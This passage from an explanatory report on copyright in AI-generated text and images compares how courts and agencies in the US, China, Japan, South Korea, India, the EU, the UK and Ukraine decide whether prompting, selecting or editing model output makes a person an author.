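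Canadian law requires an author to use "skill and judgment" and more than trivial effort. CIPPIC argues that Sahni supplied only an idea, which was to apply a certain style to a certain photograph at a certain strength, and that *The Starry Night* is a default choice for such programs. Sahni's own affidavit supports this argument. In it, he credited RAGHAV with interpreting what he had given it and described its contribution as "distinct, disparate and independent". CIPPIC contrasts him with the designer in *Lainco* (2017), who earned copyright in a structural design through long trial and error. That comparison would suit Allen better, although the designer in *Lainco* worked out the design rather than choosing among designs that a machine offered.

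The Federal Court may never reach these questions, because it must first decide whether a clinic with no commercial stake counts as an "interested person" who may challenge a registration. Excess Copyright's *Does Being Interested In Whether AI Can Be An Author* (2026) calls the application apparently unprecedented. In June 2026 the court allowed Music Publishers Canada to make submissions. In its *2025 Snapshot Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Lenczner Slaght expected a decision during 2026, but none had appeared by early December.

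In the California case, the plaintiff, a company called Suryast U.S. Enterprises, complains that the Office applied a blanket rule and never properly examined how Sahni made the image. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) suggests that Sahni's facts may be stronger than Allen's. The photograph was his, he chose the style, and it is unclear what he would have to disclaim.

In *Rose Enigma*, the Office protected only what remained visible of the artist's own drawing, which suggests an answer to that last point. By the same reasoning, Sahni would keep his claim to whatever survives of his photograph's composition and disclaim the brushstrokes, colours and textures. Choosing Van Gogh's style would not add to his claim, because a style is not expression. *Suryast* is therefore mainly a case about expressive input, and a win for Sahni would do little to help someone who starts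 with instructions alone.

### From pictures to text

The Office's case is easier to make for pictures than for text, because a written description, however long, cannot contain the image. A prompt for text can contain every word of the result, as when someone pastes in a page and asks the model only to correct the commas. Prompts for text range continuously from that to a one-line request.

An appeals court dealt with one end of this range in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991). A man had collected several maps and directed a printing firm in detail as it combined them into one. The court held that he could be the author because the job "needed only simple transcription", and added that such work must be "rote or mechanical" and must not require intellectual modification. Someone who dictates a letter to a typist easily passes this test, but someone who gives a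 model an outline usually does not, because the model has to compose the sentences.

Suppose part of a handbook tells the story of a shopkeeper's first year in business. One person types, "Write a funny story about a shopkeeper who learns bookkeeping." Another writes a 2,000-word outline with twelve scenes in a fixed order, a particular mistake in each, and thirty finished sentences for the model to include. The person who wrote the outline can still own a good deal of the output.

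| Part of the output | After the one-line request | After the 2,000-word outline |
|---|---|---|
| The subject and the humorous tone | Free to copy | Free to copy |
| The sequence of detailed scenes | The model's, so free to copy | The person's, if it is creative and specific enough |
| Sentences taken from the prompt | None | The person's |
| Sentences the model composed | Free to copy | Free to copy on the Office's view |

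A competitor could copy a model-written paragraph from either story. But retelling the second story scene by scene might infringe the copyright in the outline, even if the competitor changed every sentence. That copyright depends on the outline's content, and length alone is not enough. A prompt with two thousand words of topics, facts and requests for a friendly tone would give the writer about as little protection as the single line did.

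Running the same prompt several times can help separate the person's contribution from the model's. If ten outputs share the twelve scenes and the thirty sentences but differ in everything else, the shared parts probably came from the outline. This is useful evidence but does not prove authorship, because a model asked for the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* will tend to give the same answer every time, even though the person asking did not write it.

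### Models that follow instructions more closely

The Copyright Office's 2025 report based its conclusion about prompts on "current generally available technology", according to the summary reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Much of the Office's evidence against Allen also concerns an early version of one program, Midjourney. Its manual advised against very long prompts and warned that the program did not understand grammar as people do, and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

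The U.S. Copyright Office also told the court that nothing suggested Allen's first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th. He could only accept each image whole or reject it and try again. The Office said in a footnote that the case did not concern the newer models of early 2025, which let people edit an image step by step in plain English.

Chat-based language models already work more like those newer systems. They accept long prompts and base each reply on the conversation so far, including earlier drafts and corrections. A writer can keep eleven sentences of a paragraph and ask the model to rewrite only the twelfth. Rolling dice is a poor comparison for this process, and it will become less apt as models follow instructions more reliably.

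However, a model that follows instructions more closely does not turn an idea into expression. A ghostwriter who follows a client's every wish still writes the sentences. Likewise, "Make the ending sadder" remains an idea even if the model carries it out perfectly. A model that follows instructions more closely therefore helps a person who wrote a detailed outline claim authorship, because more of the outline survives in the output, but it doesn't help a person who typed one line asking for a Shakespearean poem about copyright law. A better model might write a more convincing poem, but the model would still determine the words.

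The hard case is a long series of small instructions about the same passage. Suppose a writer tells the model to open a paragraph with the price, compare the debt to a dripping tap, cut the second joke and end on the word "Friday", and then gives forty more directions like these. Each direction is only an idea or a short phrase, but together they may leave the model very little to decide.

*Sarony* gives this writer some support. A particular drape or angle of light is also only an idea on its own, but the Supreme Court protected the photograph that combined them. One of the choices the Court credited was "suggesting and evoking the desired expression", which Sarony did by directing Wilde, who controlled his own face. The Office would answer that an author must both conceive and execute the expression, and that the model executed it. That answer is less convincing here than it was against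 Allen, because the writer can point to each choice in the finished paragraph and to the instruction that put it there.

Even if a court accepted this argument, the writer would probably own only the particular combination of choices, not every phrase the model used to carry them out. The argument also would not establish ownership of the handbook's 3,000 unchanged words if they came from a few general requests. Giving forty directions for one paragraph is often as much work as typing it.

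## How China, Japan, South Korea and India decide

The U.S. Copyright Office holds that prompts alone cannot make someone an author. Chinese courts have no such rule, and one accepted a person's prompts and settings as authorship. Guidance from agencies in Japan and South Korea is closer to the American view. India's statute names an author even for computer-generated works. The handbook's 3,000 unchanged words can therefore have an owner in one of these countries and none in another.

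### Two machine-written texts in China

China has the most case law on AI authorship, according to the blog TechnoLlama, and its first two cases were about text. In September 2018 Feilin, a Beijing law firm, published a report on lawsuits in the film industry, using a legal database to produce the statistics and charts. Someone reposted it without the firm's name on a platform owned by Baidu, the search company. Feilin sued Baidu, which argued that software had generated the report.

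The Beijing Internet Court ruled in April 2019 that the charts had no copyright because their shapes followed from the data. The text did have copyright, because the firm's lawyers had written it themselves. The court ordered Baidu to pay 1,000 yuan plus costs. A higher court upheld the decision in May 2020, according to DLA Piper's *Can AI-generated content be protected by copyright* (2026).

The judges also considered a report that the database had generated by itself. They thought its wording might be original enough, but held that only a natural person can create a work. The developer had not written the report, and the user had only entered search terms, so neither was its author. The court still wanted to give users some reason to pay for such software and circulate the results, so it suggested that a user could mark the report to show an interest in it, but not sign it as author. TechnoLlama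 compares this to the European Union's database right, which rewards investment. Chinese copyright law contains no such right, so it is unclear what the user could stop someone who copied the report from doing.

The second case concerned a stock market report that Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published on 20 August 2018. Its program Dreamwriter wrote and published the report within two minutes of the market's close, with a note at the end that a Tencent robot had written it automatically. A website about online lending copied the report, and Tencent sued the site's operator, Yingxun.

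In November 2019 a district court in Shenzhen ruled for Tencent. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Court Backs Copyrights for AI-Created Works* (2020) calls it the first clear Chinese ruling that AI-created works can have copyright. The judges looked at both the finished article and how Tencent had produced it. Tencent's staff had chosen which data to feed in, what should trigger an article, which templates to use and how to check the result. The court found that these choices gave the article its particular form. The staff had made them before the program wrote anything, but the court said this didn't matter because the delay was part of how the tool worked.

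The copyright went to Tencent as a company. Chinese law treats an organisation as the author of a work that it directs, that reflects its intentions and for which it takes responsibility. According to Rouse's *腾讯机器人Dreamwriter撰写文章获著作权保护*, the court found that several teams had produced the article under Tencent's direction. The court awarded Tencent 1,500 yuan.

These two decisions reached different results, but both courts were looking for human choices in the text. Someone who types search terms into another company's database leaves almost everything to the software, while Tencent's staff had designed the kind of article they wanted in advance. However, Dreamwriter filled in templates, so its operators decided much more of the wording than someone who sends a language model a short request. Tencent had also both developed and used the program, so the court did not have to choose between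 a developer and a user.

### From Li v. Liu to proof of the process

In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided a copyright case about an AI-generated picture. A man named Li had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture of a young woman, which he posted online under the title *Spring Breeze Has Brought Tenderness*. A blogger named Liu used the picture, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem, and Li sued.

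Li had entered about 150 prompts describing what he wanted and what the program should leave out. He had also adjusted the settings, then revised both the prompts and the settings after seeing the first results. In court, he showed that changing a few prompts or settings produced a different picture. The court held that the prompts determined the elements of the picture, the settings affected its composition, and the later changes reflected his aesthetic judgment. It named Li as the author and rejected the developer because it had only made the tool. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

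The U.S. Copyright Office would count most of the same facts against Li, as it did against Jason Allen. The Beijing court treated Li's prompts and settings more like a photographer's choices of pose and light. The weak point in its reasoning is that getting a different picture after each change proves that Li's choices had some effect, but not that they determined the face, the pose or the folds of the clothing. Chinese courts do not have to follow each other's rulings, but DLA Piper describes this one as influential, and in September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court included it in a list of model AI cases.

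A court in Changshu, near Shanghai, reached a similar result in late 2024. An artist had used Midjourney and Photoshop to create *Half Heart*, an image in which half of a red heart and its reflection in water form a whole one, and had registered it. A property developer then had a three-dimensional installation made from the design. The court accepted that the artist had copyright in the image, but only in its two-dimensional form, and held that the installation was not a direct reproduction. It awarded him 10,000 yuan and an apology. Anyone could still use the idea of completing a heart with its reflection, just as they could if the artist had painted the picture by hand.

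In the butterfly chairs case, the claimant had used Midjourney to design translucent children's chairs shaped like butterflies and had shared the pictures online. A company then sold similar chairs, and she sued. A court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, accepted that AI images can have copyright in principle but ruled against her because she had not proved her own creative contribution. An appeals court in Suzhou upheld the ruling in 2025.

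Part of the problem was that she could not reproduce the pictures with the same prompts. DLA Piper explains that this pointed to the randomness of the program and to a lack of expression from the author. The reasoning makes sense for the details that changed, because if one prompt produces ten chairs with ten different wings, the prompt did not determine the wings.

But failing to regenerate an image is weak evidence about the rest of the user's contribution. The ten chairs might share a dozen features that the prompt did specify, and those could still be the user's. The company may also have updated its model since the first attempt, or may not let users fix the seed. Li had an advantage because Stable Diffusion gives users much more control over such settings than most online services do. Requiring exact regeneration would therefore favor people who use software like Stable Diffusion. The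 requirement would also be nearly impossible to meet for a chapter written with a chatbot, because every reply depends on the whole conversation before it.

In a case announced in September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court asked for records made when the work was created. The claimant wanted copyright in an AI-generated picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. The court said that a claimant must explain, with evidence, the idea behind the picture, the prompts, and how he selected and changed the results. This claimant had not kept the original records and offered a simulation he made afterwards. The court rejected the claim. Original records are better evidence than a simulation, which can show that a person is able to write detailed prompts but not that he did so when making the picture.

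Two years earlier the same court had protected Li's picture under the same legal standard, which required the claimant to have made an original intellectual contribution. In the later case, the court required stricter proof of that contribution. This matters for text because a finished paragraph contains even less evidence of its origin than a picture does. Someone who gives a model forty careful directions and deletes the conversation is in the same position as the owner of the pendant picture.

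### Which Chinese courts now decide

In October 2025 the Supreme People's Court moved AI copyright cases from China's three specialised internet courts, in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou, to ordinary local courts. DLA Piper reads the change as a sign that the Supreme People's Court considers the law relatively settled.

That reading is plausible, since local courts had already decided the *Half Heart* and butterfly chairs cases without help from Beijing. But the change also spreads the cases among many judges who have never handled one. The decisions all require a person to make an original contribution, but each judge decides how many prompts, edits and saved drafts are enough. Claimants with very similar records could therefore get different rulings in different cities.

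Local judges have some guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, which issued its first guidelines devoted to AI disputes on 7 September 2026. According to *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026), the 24 articles cover copyright, training data, deepfakes, price discrimination and accidents involving self-driving cars.

### Japan looks at what the instructions contain

Japan's Copyright Act defines a work as a creative expression of thoughts or feelings. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright, explained how this definition applies to AI in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024). Courts do not have to follow it, but it is the most detailed official account of Japanese law on this point.

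The agency says that material generated by AI on its own is not a work. If a person used the AI as a tool to express something creatively, that person is the author. To tell the two apart, the agency looks at three things:

- **The instructions.** Detailed instructions that amount to creative expression make copyright more likely. Long instructions that contain only ideas do not.
- **The number of attempts.** Generating many versions does not count by itself. It can help if the person looks at each result and revises the instructions in response.
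- **The choice among results.** Simply picking one output is not enough, although the agency leaves room for cases where the selection involves creativity.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs and the U.S. Copyright Office treat edited text almost the same way. A person who edits or adds to a model's output has copyright in the creative changes but not in the rest. The two offices differ on prompts. The U.S. office generally doubts that prompts give a person enough control over the output of current models, while the Japanese agency looks at what each prompt contained. A writer who specifies the order of the argument, the images and several of the phrases may therefore have copyright in the output in Japan, even with current models.

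In November 2025 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that police in Chiba, near Tokyo, had referred a man to prosecutors for copying someone else's AI-generated picture and using it on a book cover. The creator had used Stable Diffusion and said he had entered more than 20,000 instructions. The police concluded that the picture was a work under copyright law.

A police referral has much less legal weight than a judgment. Under the agency's factors, the 20,000 attempts matter only if the creator was steering them. A court would need to see what he asked for and how he changed his requests as the results came in, which is roughly what the Beijing court required in the pendant case.

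### South Korea registers the human part

South Korea's Copyright Act defines a work as a creative production that expresses human thoughts and emotions. Because it includes the word "human", this definition is less open to dispute than Japan's. In 2025 the culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission, the public body that registers copyrights, published a guide to registering works made with generative AI.

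The Commission registers only what a person added creatively, by revising AI output or by selecting and arranging it. Applicants must describe their contribution, and the registration covers only that. Deliberately making a false registration is a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won.

The best-known Korean example is *AI Suro's Wife*, a short film whose makers used AI tools for the images, voices and music. The Korea Copyright Commission registered it as a compilation at the end of 2023. The makers hold copyright in how they selected and arranged the material, but not in any individual generated image. This right is as narrow as the one American officials recognized in Elisa Shupe's novel a few months later.

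A Korean writer can register an edited text, but probably not a chapter that came straight from a model. Registration is optional, because copyright arises without it. Registration creates a presumption in favour of the registered author that an opponent can try to disprove, so the courts could still treat prompts more generously than the Commission does.

### India's "person who causes the work to be created"

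India amended its Copyright Act in 1994 to deal with works made by computers. Section 2(d) defines who counts as the author of each kind of work. For computer-generated writing, drama, music and art, the author is "the person who causes the work to be created" (section 2(d)(vi)).

Stephen Thaler tested this provision with *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture that American courts refused to protect. He applied to register it in May 2022, naming himself as owner and his AI system DABUS as author. One of his lawyers was Ankit Sahni, the man behind *Suryast*. The application was still undecided in April 2026, when the Delhi High Court told the Copyright Office to rule on it, preferably within eight weeks.

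On 31 August 2026, in the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), the Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, rejected the application because DABUS is neither a human nor an organisation with legal personality, such as a company. Thaler could not acquire a copyright from DABUS, because DABUS could neither own one nor sign it over to him. Owning the machine did not give him the copyright either, because the Registrar held that owning a computer gives nobody a general right to everything it generates.

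Thaler argued that DABUS was the "immediate and operative cause" of the picture and that he was only a distant, "upstream" cause. The Registrar replied that the statute makes no such distinction. Its test is which person was responsible for the work's coming into existence, even if a machine performed the last step. The Registrar compared DABUS to the editors, typists and printers who help produce a book without becoming its author.

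The Registrar also named Thaler as the person who had caused the picture to be created, though he did not need to decide this. Thaler had built and configured the system, taken the photographs it learned from, chosen the words and sentences, written descriptions linking the two, and started the process. The Registrar offered to let him correct the form during the hearing. Thaler refused to be named as author unless the register also recognised DABUS as the generator, and he lost. The Registrar left open whether a neutral note about the technology could be added to the register if the request were properly worded.

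The Registrar also found the picture original, which makes the decision very different from the American one. Indian law requires a minimum of creativity, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2008), a dispute over edited versions of court judgments. The Registrar found enough creativity in the picture's colours, forms and composition. He held that Thaler did not need to choose each of them by hand. It was enough that a person had supplied and curated the inputs and had configured and started a non-trivial process.

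This is the most doubtful step in the decision. Earlier in the same order, the Registrar wrote that the expression must originate from the author, but he also accepted Thaler's account that the composition came from DABUS. He addressed this conflict by treating originality and authorship as separate questions. The originality requirement concerns whether the finished work has some creative character of its own, and section 2(d)(vi) then identifies the person whom the law treats as its author. Thaler and an independent lawyer appointed by the Registrar to assist with the case had also argued that section 2(d)(vi) would have little practical use if a work did not qualify for copyright whenever no human had chosen its final form. The concern is reasonable, but a court might still limit the provision to works in which a person's skill is visible.

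No court had ruled on the decision by early December 2026. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that Thaler appealed, and that on 26 November the Delhi High Court set the next hearing for March 2027 and asked the Copyright Office to respond. The appeal may not resolve the doubt about originality, because Thaler won on that point and has no reason to challenge it, and the Copyright Office made the finding itself.

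The order leaves much unsettled for people who use somebody else's model. MLex, a legal news service, notes that Thaler's unusually extensive involvement made him easy to identify as the author. Someone who only prompts, selects or edits has much less involvement to cite. Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India* warns against reading the order as a general rule that a system's developer, owner or operator is the author of its output. The Registrar required a sufficient connection between the person and the particular work.

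In India, a government committee set up in April 2025 was supposed to publish a paper by February 2026 on whether AI-generated content can have copyright and who its author is. The committee had still not prepared the paper in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Who owns the 3,000 unchanged words

Ownership of the handbook's 3,000 unchanged words depends on how the person obtained them. The table compares two cases. In the first, the person made a few general requests, such as "Write a friendly chapter about late invoices." In the second, the person gave many detailed directions, revised them after each draft and saved the whole conversation.

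| Country | Owner after a few general requests | Owner after detailed, recorded directions |
|---|---|---|
| China | Nobody | Probably the person |
| Japan | Nobody | The person, if the directions amount to creative expression |
| South Korea | Nobody | Probably nobody, apart from wording the person supplied |
| India | Probably the person, but no court has confirmed it | The person, with a stronger claim |

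In China, the person who made general requests is in much the same position as the user who typed search terms into the legal database. Saving the conversation would not help, because it would show how little the person had contributed. The detailed directions resemble Li's prompts and revisions, and the records would meet the demand for evidence that defeated the pendant claim. *Li v. Liu* and later cases concerned pictures, but their test is not limited to pictures. The argument should be at least as strong for text, because a written instruction can determine more of a paragraph than of an image.

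If the person wrote the handbook as an employee, the Chinese copyright might belong to the company. The Tencent decision would support this if the company had directed the project, set its aims and taken responsibility for the result. A freelancer working alone would own the copyright, as Li did.

General requests to the model don't support a claim of authorship in Japan or South Korea, but the two countries may treat detailed directions differently. A Japanese judge who followed the agency's factors would separate expression from ideas in the directions, giving no weight to "make it funnier" but possibly a good deal to a specified sequence of scenes and images. The Korean registration guide emphasizes what a person does to the output afterwards, so creatively rewriting 300 of the 3,000 words would probably strengthen the person's claim more than another fifty prompts.

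India is the only one of the four countries where a few general requests might be enough to make the user the author, but its decision is the hardest to predict. The developer built the model, but the Registrar held that designing a system does not make someone the author of every output. The user is the only person who set out to obtain this particular chapter and caused the model to write it, so if section 2(d)(vi) gives the chapter an author, the user is the best candidate. But Thaler did much more than make a request. He supplied the photographs, the sentences and the system itself, and the Registrar relied on all of these acts together. The Delhi High Court could uphold that reasoning and still hold that someone who types one line into a chatbot does not legally cause the work to be created.

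## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and Ukraine decide, and texts published across borders

Like India's later rule on computer-generated works, section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 assigns an author to a text that no human wrote. Ukraine gives such texts a separate right that is not copyright. The European Union has neither rule, so a model's output gets copyright there only if it meets the ordinary test for human work.

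### The European standard

Copyright in the EU is still national law, but courts in all 27 member states must follow the EU Court of Justice's definition of a "work". A work has to be its "author's own intellectual creation".

The court applied this standard to newspaper text in *Infopaq* (2009). A Danish media-monitoring company scanned articles and kept each search term with the five words on either side of it. The court held that nobody owns single words, but a writer creates something by choosing, ordering and combining them. Copyright can therefore protect even an eleven-word extract if it expresses the writer's own creation. It left the Danish judges to decide whether these extracts did. Under *Infopaq*, a dispute over a mixed text can be about a single sentence.

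*Painer* (2011) concerned newspapers' use of portraits that an Austrian photographer, Eva-Maria Painer, had taken of a child, Natascha Kampusch. The court said that a portrait photographer can make "free and creative choices" before taking the picture, while taking it (framing, angle, atmosphere) and afterwards (developing technique or software), and that these choices give the picture a "personal touch". A person writing with a model also makes choices before, during and after the model generates text, so *Painer* gives some support to their claim to authorship. But unlike Painer's choices, which showed in her portraits, many of a prompter's choices can't be seen in the text.

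In *Cofemel* (2019), a dispute over jeans and sweatshirts, the court held that a work must reflect its author's personality and be identifiable precisely and objectively enough for others to know what they may not copy. A striking appearance does not make an object a work. If technical considerations, rules or other constraints left no room for creative freedom, there is no copyright. Even the human-written parts of an instructional text may therefore be unprotected. For example, "Enter the date, the invoice number and the amount" is close to the only sensible way to give that instruction.

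### A contract signing in Prague

Prague's municipal court (Městský soud v Praze) issued the first Czech ruling on generative AI in October 2023. According to *The first Czech case on generative AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024), a man used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make a picture for his website. His prompt asked for two parties signing a contract in a formal setting, such as a law office in Prague, and ended with "Show only hands." The defendant copied the picture onto its own website. The man asked the court to declare him the author and order the picture's removal, but the court dismissed both claims.

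One reason was lack of proof. Czech law defines an author as the natural person who created the work, and The IPKat (2024) reports that the man offered only his own testimony that DALL-E had followed his specific instructions. The judge also found, according to the translation in IRIS Legal Observations, that the man "did not personally create the work" and that the prompt was at most the picture's theme or an idea for it.

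DLA Piper takes the decision to mean that a prompter could be the author if he proved a unique creative contribution. The court's interest in evidence supports this reading, since evidence would be pointless if no prompt could be enough. The remark about themes and ideas weighs against it. The prompt was two sentences long, so the judge did not have to decide whether a more detailed one could be enough. Better records would probably not have saved the claim, because they would have shown only that the man asked for hands and a contract.

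### Three logos in Munich

A claimant in Munich gave the court his prompts and still lost, so a lack of evidence was not the problem. Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?* calls the judgment of 13 February 2026 the first by a German court on a prompter's claim to authorship. The judgment, AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), quotes the prompts at length.

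The claimant had made three logos with an AI system. He and an acquaintance had been arguing about whether such logos could have copyright, and the acquaintance put them on his own website despite a warning that he might be sued. The judge saw signs that the two men were in court partly out of academic interest, and noted that courts do not exist to write legal opinions. Both men insisted that they also had a real dispute, and the judge could not disprove it.

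| Logo | What the claimant contributed | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop with a law book floating in front of it | Two lines asking for a "simple but unusual" logo | They contained no creative decision |
| An envelope in front of a building with columns | A prompt of 1,700 characters, which he had tested | Most of it was general, and it left the choice of symbols and some colours to the model |
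| A handshake and a ringing bell | A short brief, a choice among four results, then several rounds of changes | The brief read like a commission, and the changes corrected errors or were small and open-ended |

The court did not rule out authorship through prompts. It held that a person's creative influence can build up over successive prompts, but that the creative elements in the prompts must dominate the output so strongly that the whole can count as that person's own original creation. The number of prompts does not matter if they leave the design decisions to the model. Neither the time spent nor the claimant's paid subscription mattered.

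The envelope prompt, for example, asked the model to produce something "distinctly original, with clear evidence of creative interpretation", but the claimant needed to supply that creativity himself.

The plaintiff had compared himself to a sculptor who chips at a stone and checks after each step whether it matches his idea. The defendant answered that the model was more like a contractor whose methods nobody can inspect. Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, argues that the debate about protecting AI output depends on whether people see the system as a mere tool or as something more. The Munich court used this language too, asking whether the model was closer to an aid than to an independent instrument of creation. But it decided the case on the content of the prompts. That is a better guide than either metaphor, because whether a model resembles a tool or a contractor depends on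 whether the person dictates a paragraph or only asks for one.

The word "dominate" is harder to defend, because *Infopaq* protects small parts of a text if they express the author's creation, whether or not the author dominated the rest. Suppose a person gives a model three original sentences and the model adds thirty more around them. The person has not dominated the page, but should still own the three sentences. The Munich judge had no reason to consider this, because the claimant wanted protection for entire logos and could not point to a part that was his. A German court dealing with a mixed text would probably have to assess it sentence by sentence. The Munich ruling comes from a local court, the lowest level in Germany, so other judges need not adopt its wording.

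For writers, the kind of instruction matters. The claimant's "Make the hands a bit more filigree" resembles "make the third paragraph drier". The model decides how to carry out such requests, so even forty of them may contribute very little. An instruction to open with the price and compare the debt to a dripping tap adds something identifiable to the paragraph.

### Italy puts the rule in its statute

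In 2023 Italy's Supreme Court considered a digital image of a flower that the broadcaster RAI had used as scenery for the Sanremo song festival. RAI argued that software had generated the image. The court answered that using software does not exclude authorship, but judges must check how much of the creative work the program did. DLA Piper suggests that the same reasoning could apply to works made with AI.

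Italy's parliament then amended the first article of the Italian copyright act to address AI directly, through Article 25 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025. The act now covers works of "human" intellect, including those created with the help of AI tools, as long as they result from the author's intellectual work.

The amendment rules out naming a machine as the author and confirms that a writer does not lose the copyright in their own contribution by using a model. It doesn't define how much intellectual work is enough. Spending a week on prompts should not be enough by itself, even if that is intellectual work in the ordinary sense. The Court of Justice's definition of a work applies in Italy too, and in *Football Dataco* (2012), a case about football fixture lists, the court held that labour and skill do not count unless they express originality.

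### Section 9(3) in the United Kingdom

The UK inherited the EU's originality test, and its Court of Appeal applied it in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023), a case about the on-screen display of financial software. A text that a person writes with a model's help gets ordinary copyright, which lasts for the author's life plus seventy years.

The 1988 Act adds a second kind of protection, for a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Under section 9(3), the author is taken to be whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts fifty years. That person gets no moral rights in the work, such as the right to be named.

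Lord Young of Graffham, the minister responsible for the bill, described it as the world's first copyright legislation to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Parliament had in mind material such as weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems. These were expensive to produce in the 1980s, and it was unclear whether ordinary copyright covered them.

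Section 9(3) applies only to original works. When Parliament passed the Act, British courts judged originality mainly by whether a work came from its author's own skill and labour, but today they ask whether it reflects the author's creative choices and personal touch. A work with no human author has nobody whose personal touch it could reflect, so no such work can meet the section's requirements if they are read literally.

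The government doubts that a court would go that far, because Parliament clearly meant the section to have some effect. A judge could give it effect by asking whether the text would be original if a person had written the same words. India's Registrar did something similar in Thaler's case when he treated originality and authorship as separate questions. A judge could also apply the older test of skill and labour to computer-generated works alone. No British ruling on a language model supports either approach.

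### The player and the designer

If section 9(3) does apply, the UK government thinks the person who made the arrangements will usually be the person who typed the prompt. DLA Piper points out that the developer could cite a 2006 case, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, to claim that role.

Nova made a coin-operated pool game and accused two rivals of copying it. Among other things, it claimed copyright in the successive images that the program assembled on screen during play. The judge held that, if these were computer-generated works, their author was the game's designer, who had devised the look of the elements and the rules for combining them, and had written the program. The player had made none of the arrangements for creating the images. Nova still lost, because what the rivals had taken was too general to count as copying its expression.

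The 1988 Act also uses the phrase about "arrangements" to define a film's producer, the person who gets the film made without necessarily writing or shooting any of it. That description suits the user of a language model better than the company that developed it. The developer can argue that, like the designer of the pool game, it wrote the program and determined how the output comes about. But the designer had supplied the table, the balls and the cue, and every possible image was a combination of them. A model's developer has prepared nothing in particular about late invoices, and the chapter on them exists because a user wanted one.

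The dispute may rarely reach a court. OpenAI told the government that it does not claim copyright in generated output, and many providers' terms pass any rights to the user. Such a clause might transfer a copyright in Britain, though in the United States there is often no copyright to transfer.

### The planned repeal

The government wants to abolish this protection. Its consultation closed in February 2025, and 78 per cent of those who answered the relevant question in the online survey opposed keeping it. Many had links to the creative industries, and some had copied template answers, so the percentage is weak evidence of public opinion. Hardly anybody, including AI companies, defended section 9(3), which is more telling. Among the minority who said how removal would affect their own organisation, 41 per cent expected some harm, but the most common worry in their written answers was confusion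 about the law.

Other respondents proposed keeping a weaker right lasting two to ten years. The government was not persuaded and found little evidence that anyone relies on the protection. It also noted that the United States and China attract more AI investment without it. In its report of 18 March 2026, the government therefore proposed removing section 9(3) unless evidence of its value emerges, while leaving protection for AI-assisted works unchanged.

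Parliament had not repealed section 9(3) by early December 2026. In the summer, RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* still described repeal as the preferred option. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister for creative industries asking which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. She added that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take. Her letter did not mention section 9(3), which suggests that repeal is not a top priority.

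Some British rights in a machine-written book would survive repeal. The publisher of a printed edition has a separate right in its typographical arrangement, or page layout, for twenty-five years. This stops a rival from scanning and reprinting the pages but not from retyping the words. The producer of an audiobook has a right in the recording, even if a speech program reads the text. The law protects the investment in an edition or recording regardless of creativity, so a recording of birdsong also qualifies.

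### Ukraine's separate right

Ukraine avoided the British contradiction by not requiring originality. Article 33 of its Law on Copyright and Related Rights, in force since 1 January 2023, creates a special right in "non-original objects" that a computer program generates. The object must differ from existing similar objects and be generated without the direct participation of a natural person. The article doesn't cover works that people create with the help of computers, which get ordinary copyright if they are original.

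The right begins when the program generates the object and ends twenty-five years after 1 January of the following year. It covers economic uses such as copying and selling, but includes no moral rights. It can belong to the holder of rights in the program or to the program's lawful user. A language model's developer and its customer both qualify, so the contract between them matters a great deal.

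The phrase "direct participation" is the hardest to apply to text. If typing a prompt counts as participation, a chapter written by a chatbot could get neither form of protection, because it has too much human involvement for the special right and too little creativity for copyright. If a prompt does not count, the special right covers the handbook's 3,000 unchanged words. The second reading makes more sense, because somebody has to start almost every program, and a right that disappeared whenever a person gave an instruction would cover very little. The text must also differ from earlier texts, so when two users ask for a standard paragraph about keeping receipts and receive nearly the same one, the later user may get no right.

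### The same handbook in four cities

An author who posts a text online publishes it in many countries at once, but does not receive one worldwide copyright. The Berne Convention, a treaty that more than 180 countries have joined, requires each country to give foreign authors the same rights in their works as its own authors, a rule called national treatment. Under the convention, protection in one country also does not depend on whether the work is protected in its home country. The law of the country where the author claims protection determines the extent of that protection, and EU regulations require courts to apply the same principle to infringement.

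Suppose the author posts the handbook on a website, and a rival in each of New York, London, Munich and Beijing copies it. The table lists what the author could claim in each city if the 3,000 unchanged words came from a few general requests.

| Part of the handbook | New York | London | Munich | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 words the person typed | The wording | The wording | The wording | The wording |
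| 3,000 generated words, unchanged | Nothing | Probably the wording, under section 9(3) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2,000 generated words, heavily rewritten | The creative changes | The creative changes, and probably the model's first version | The creative changes | The creative changes |
| 1,000 typed words, rephrased by the model | Whatever survives of the draft | Whatever survives of the draft; the rest is unclear | Whatever survives of the draft | Whatever survives of the draft |

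The result differs in London because of section 9(3), but that section does not fit every part of the handbook. The model's first version of the 2,000 words had no human author, so it could be a computer-generated work in its own right. The 1,000 rephrased words still contain some of the person's expression, so they have a human author at least in part, and section 9(3) may not cover the wording the model added.

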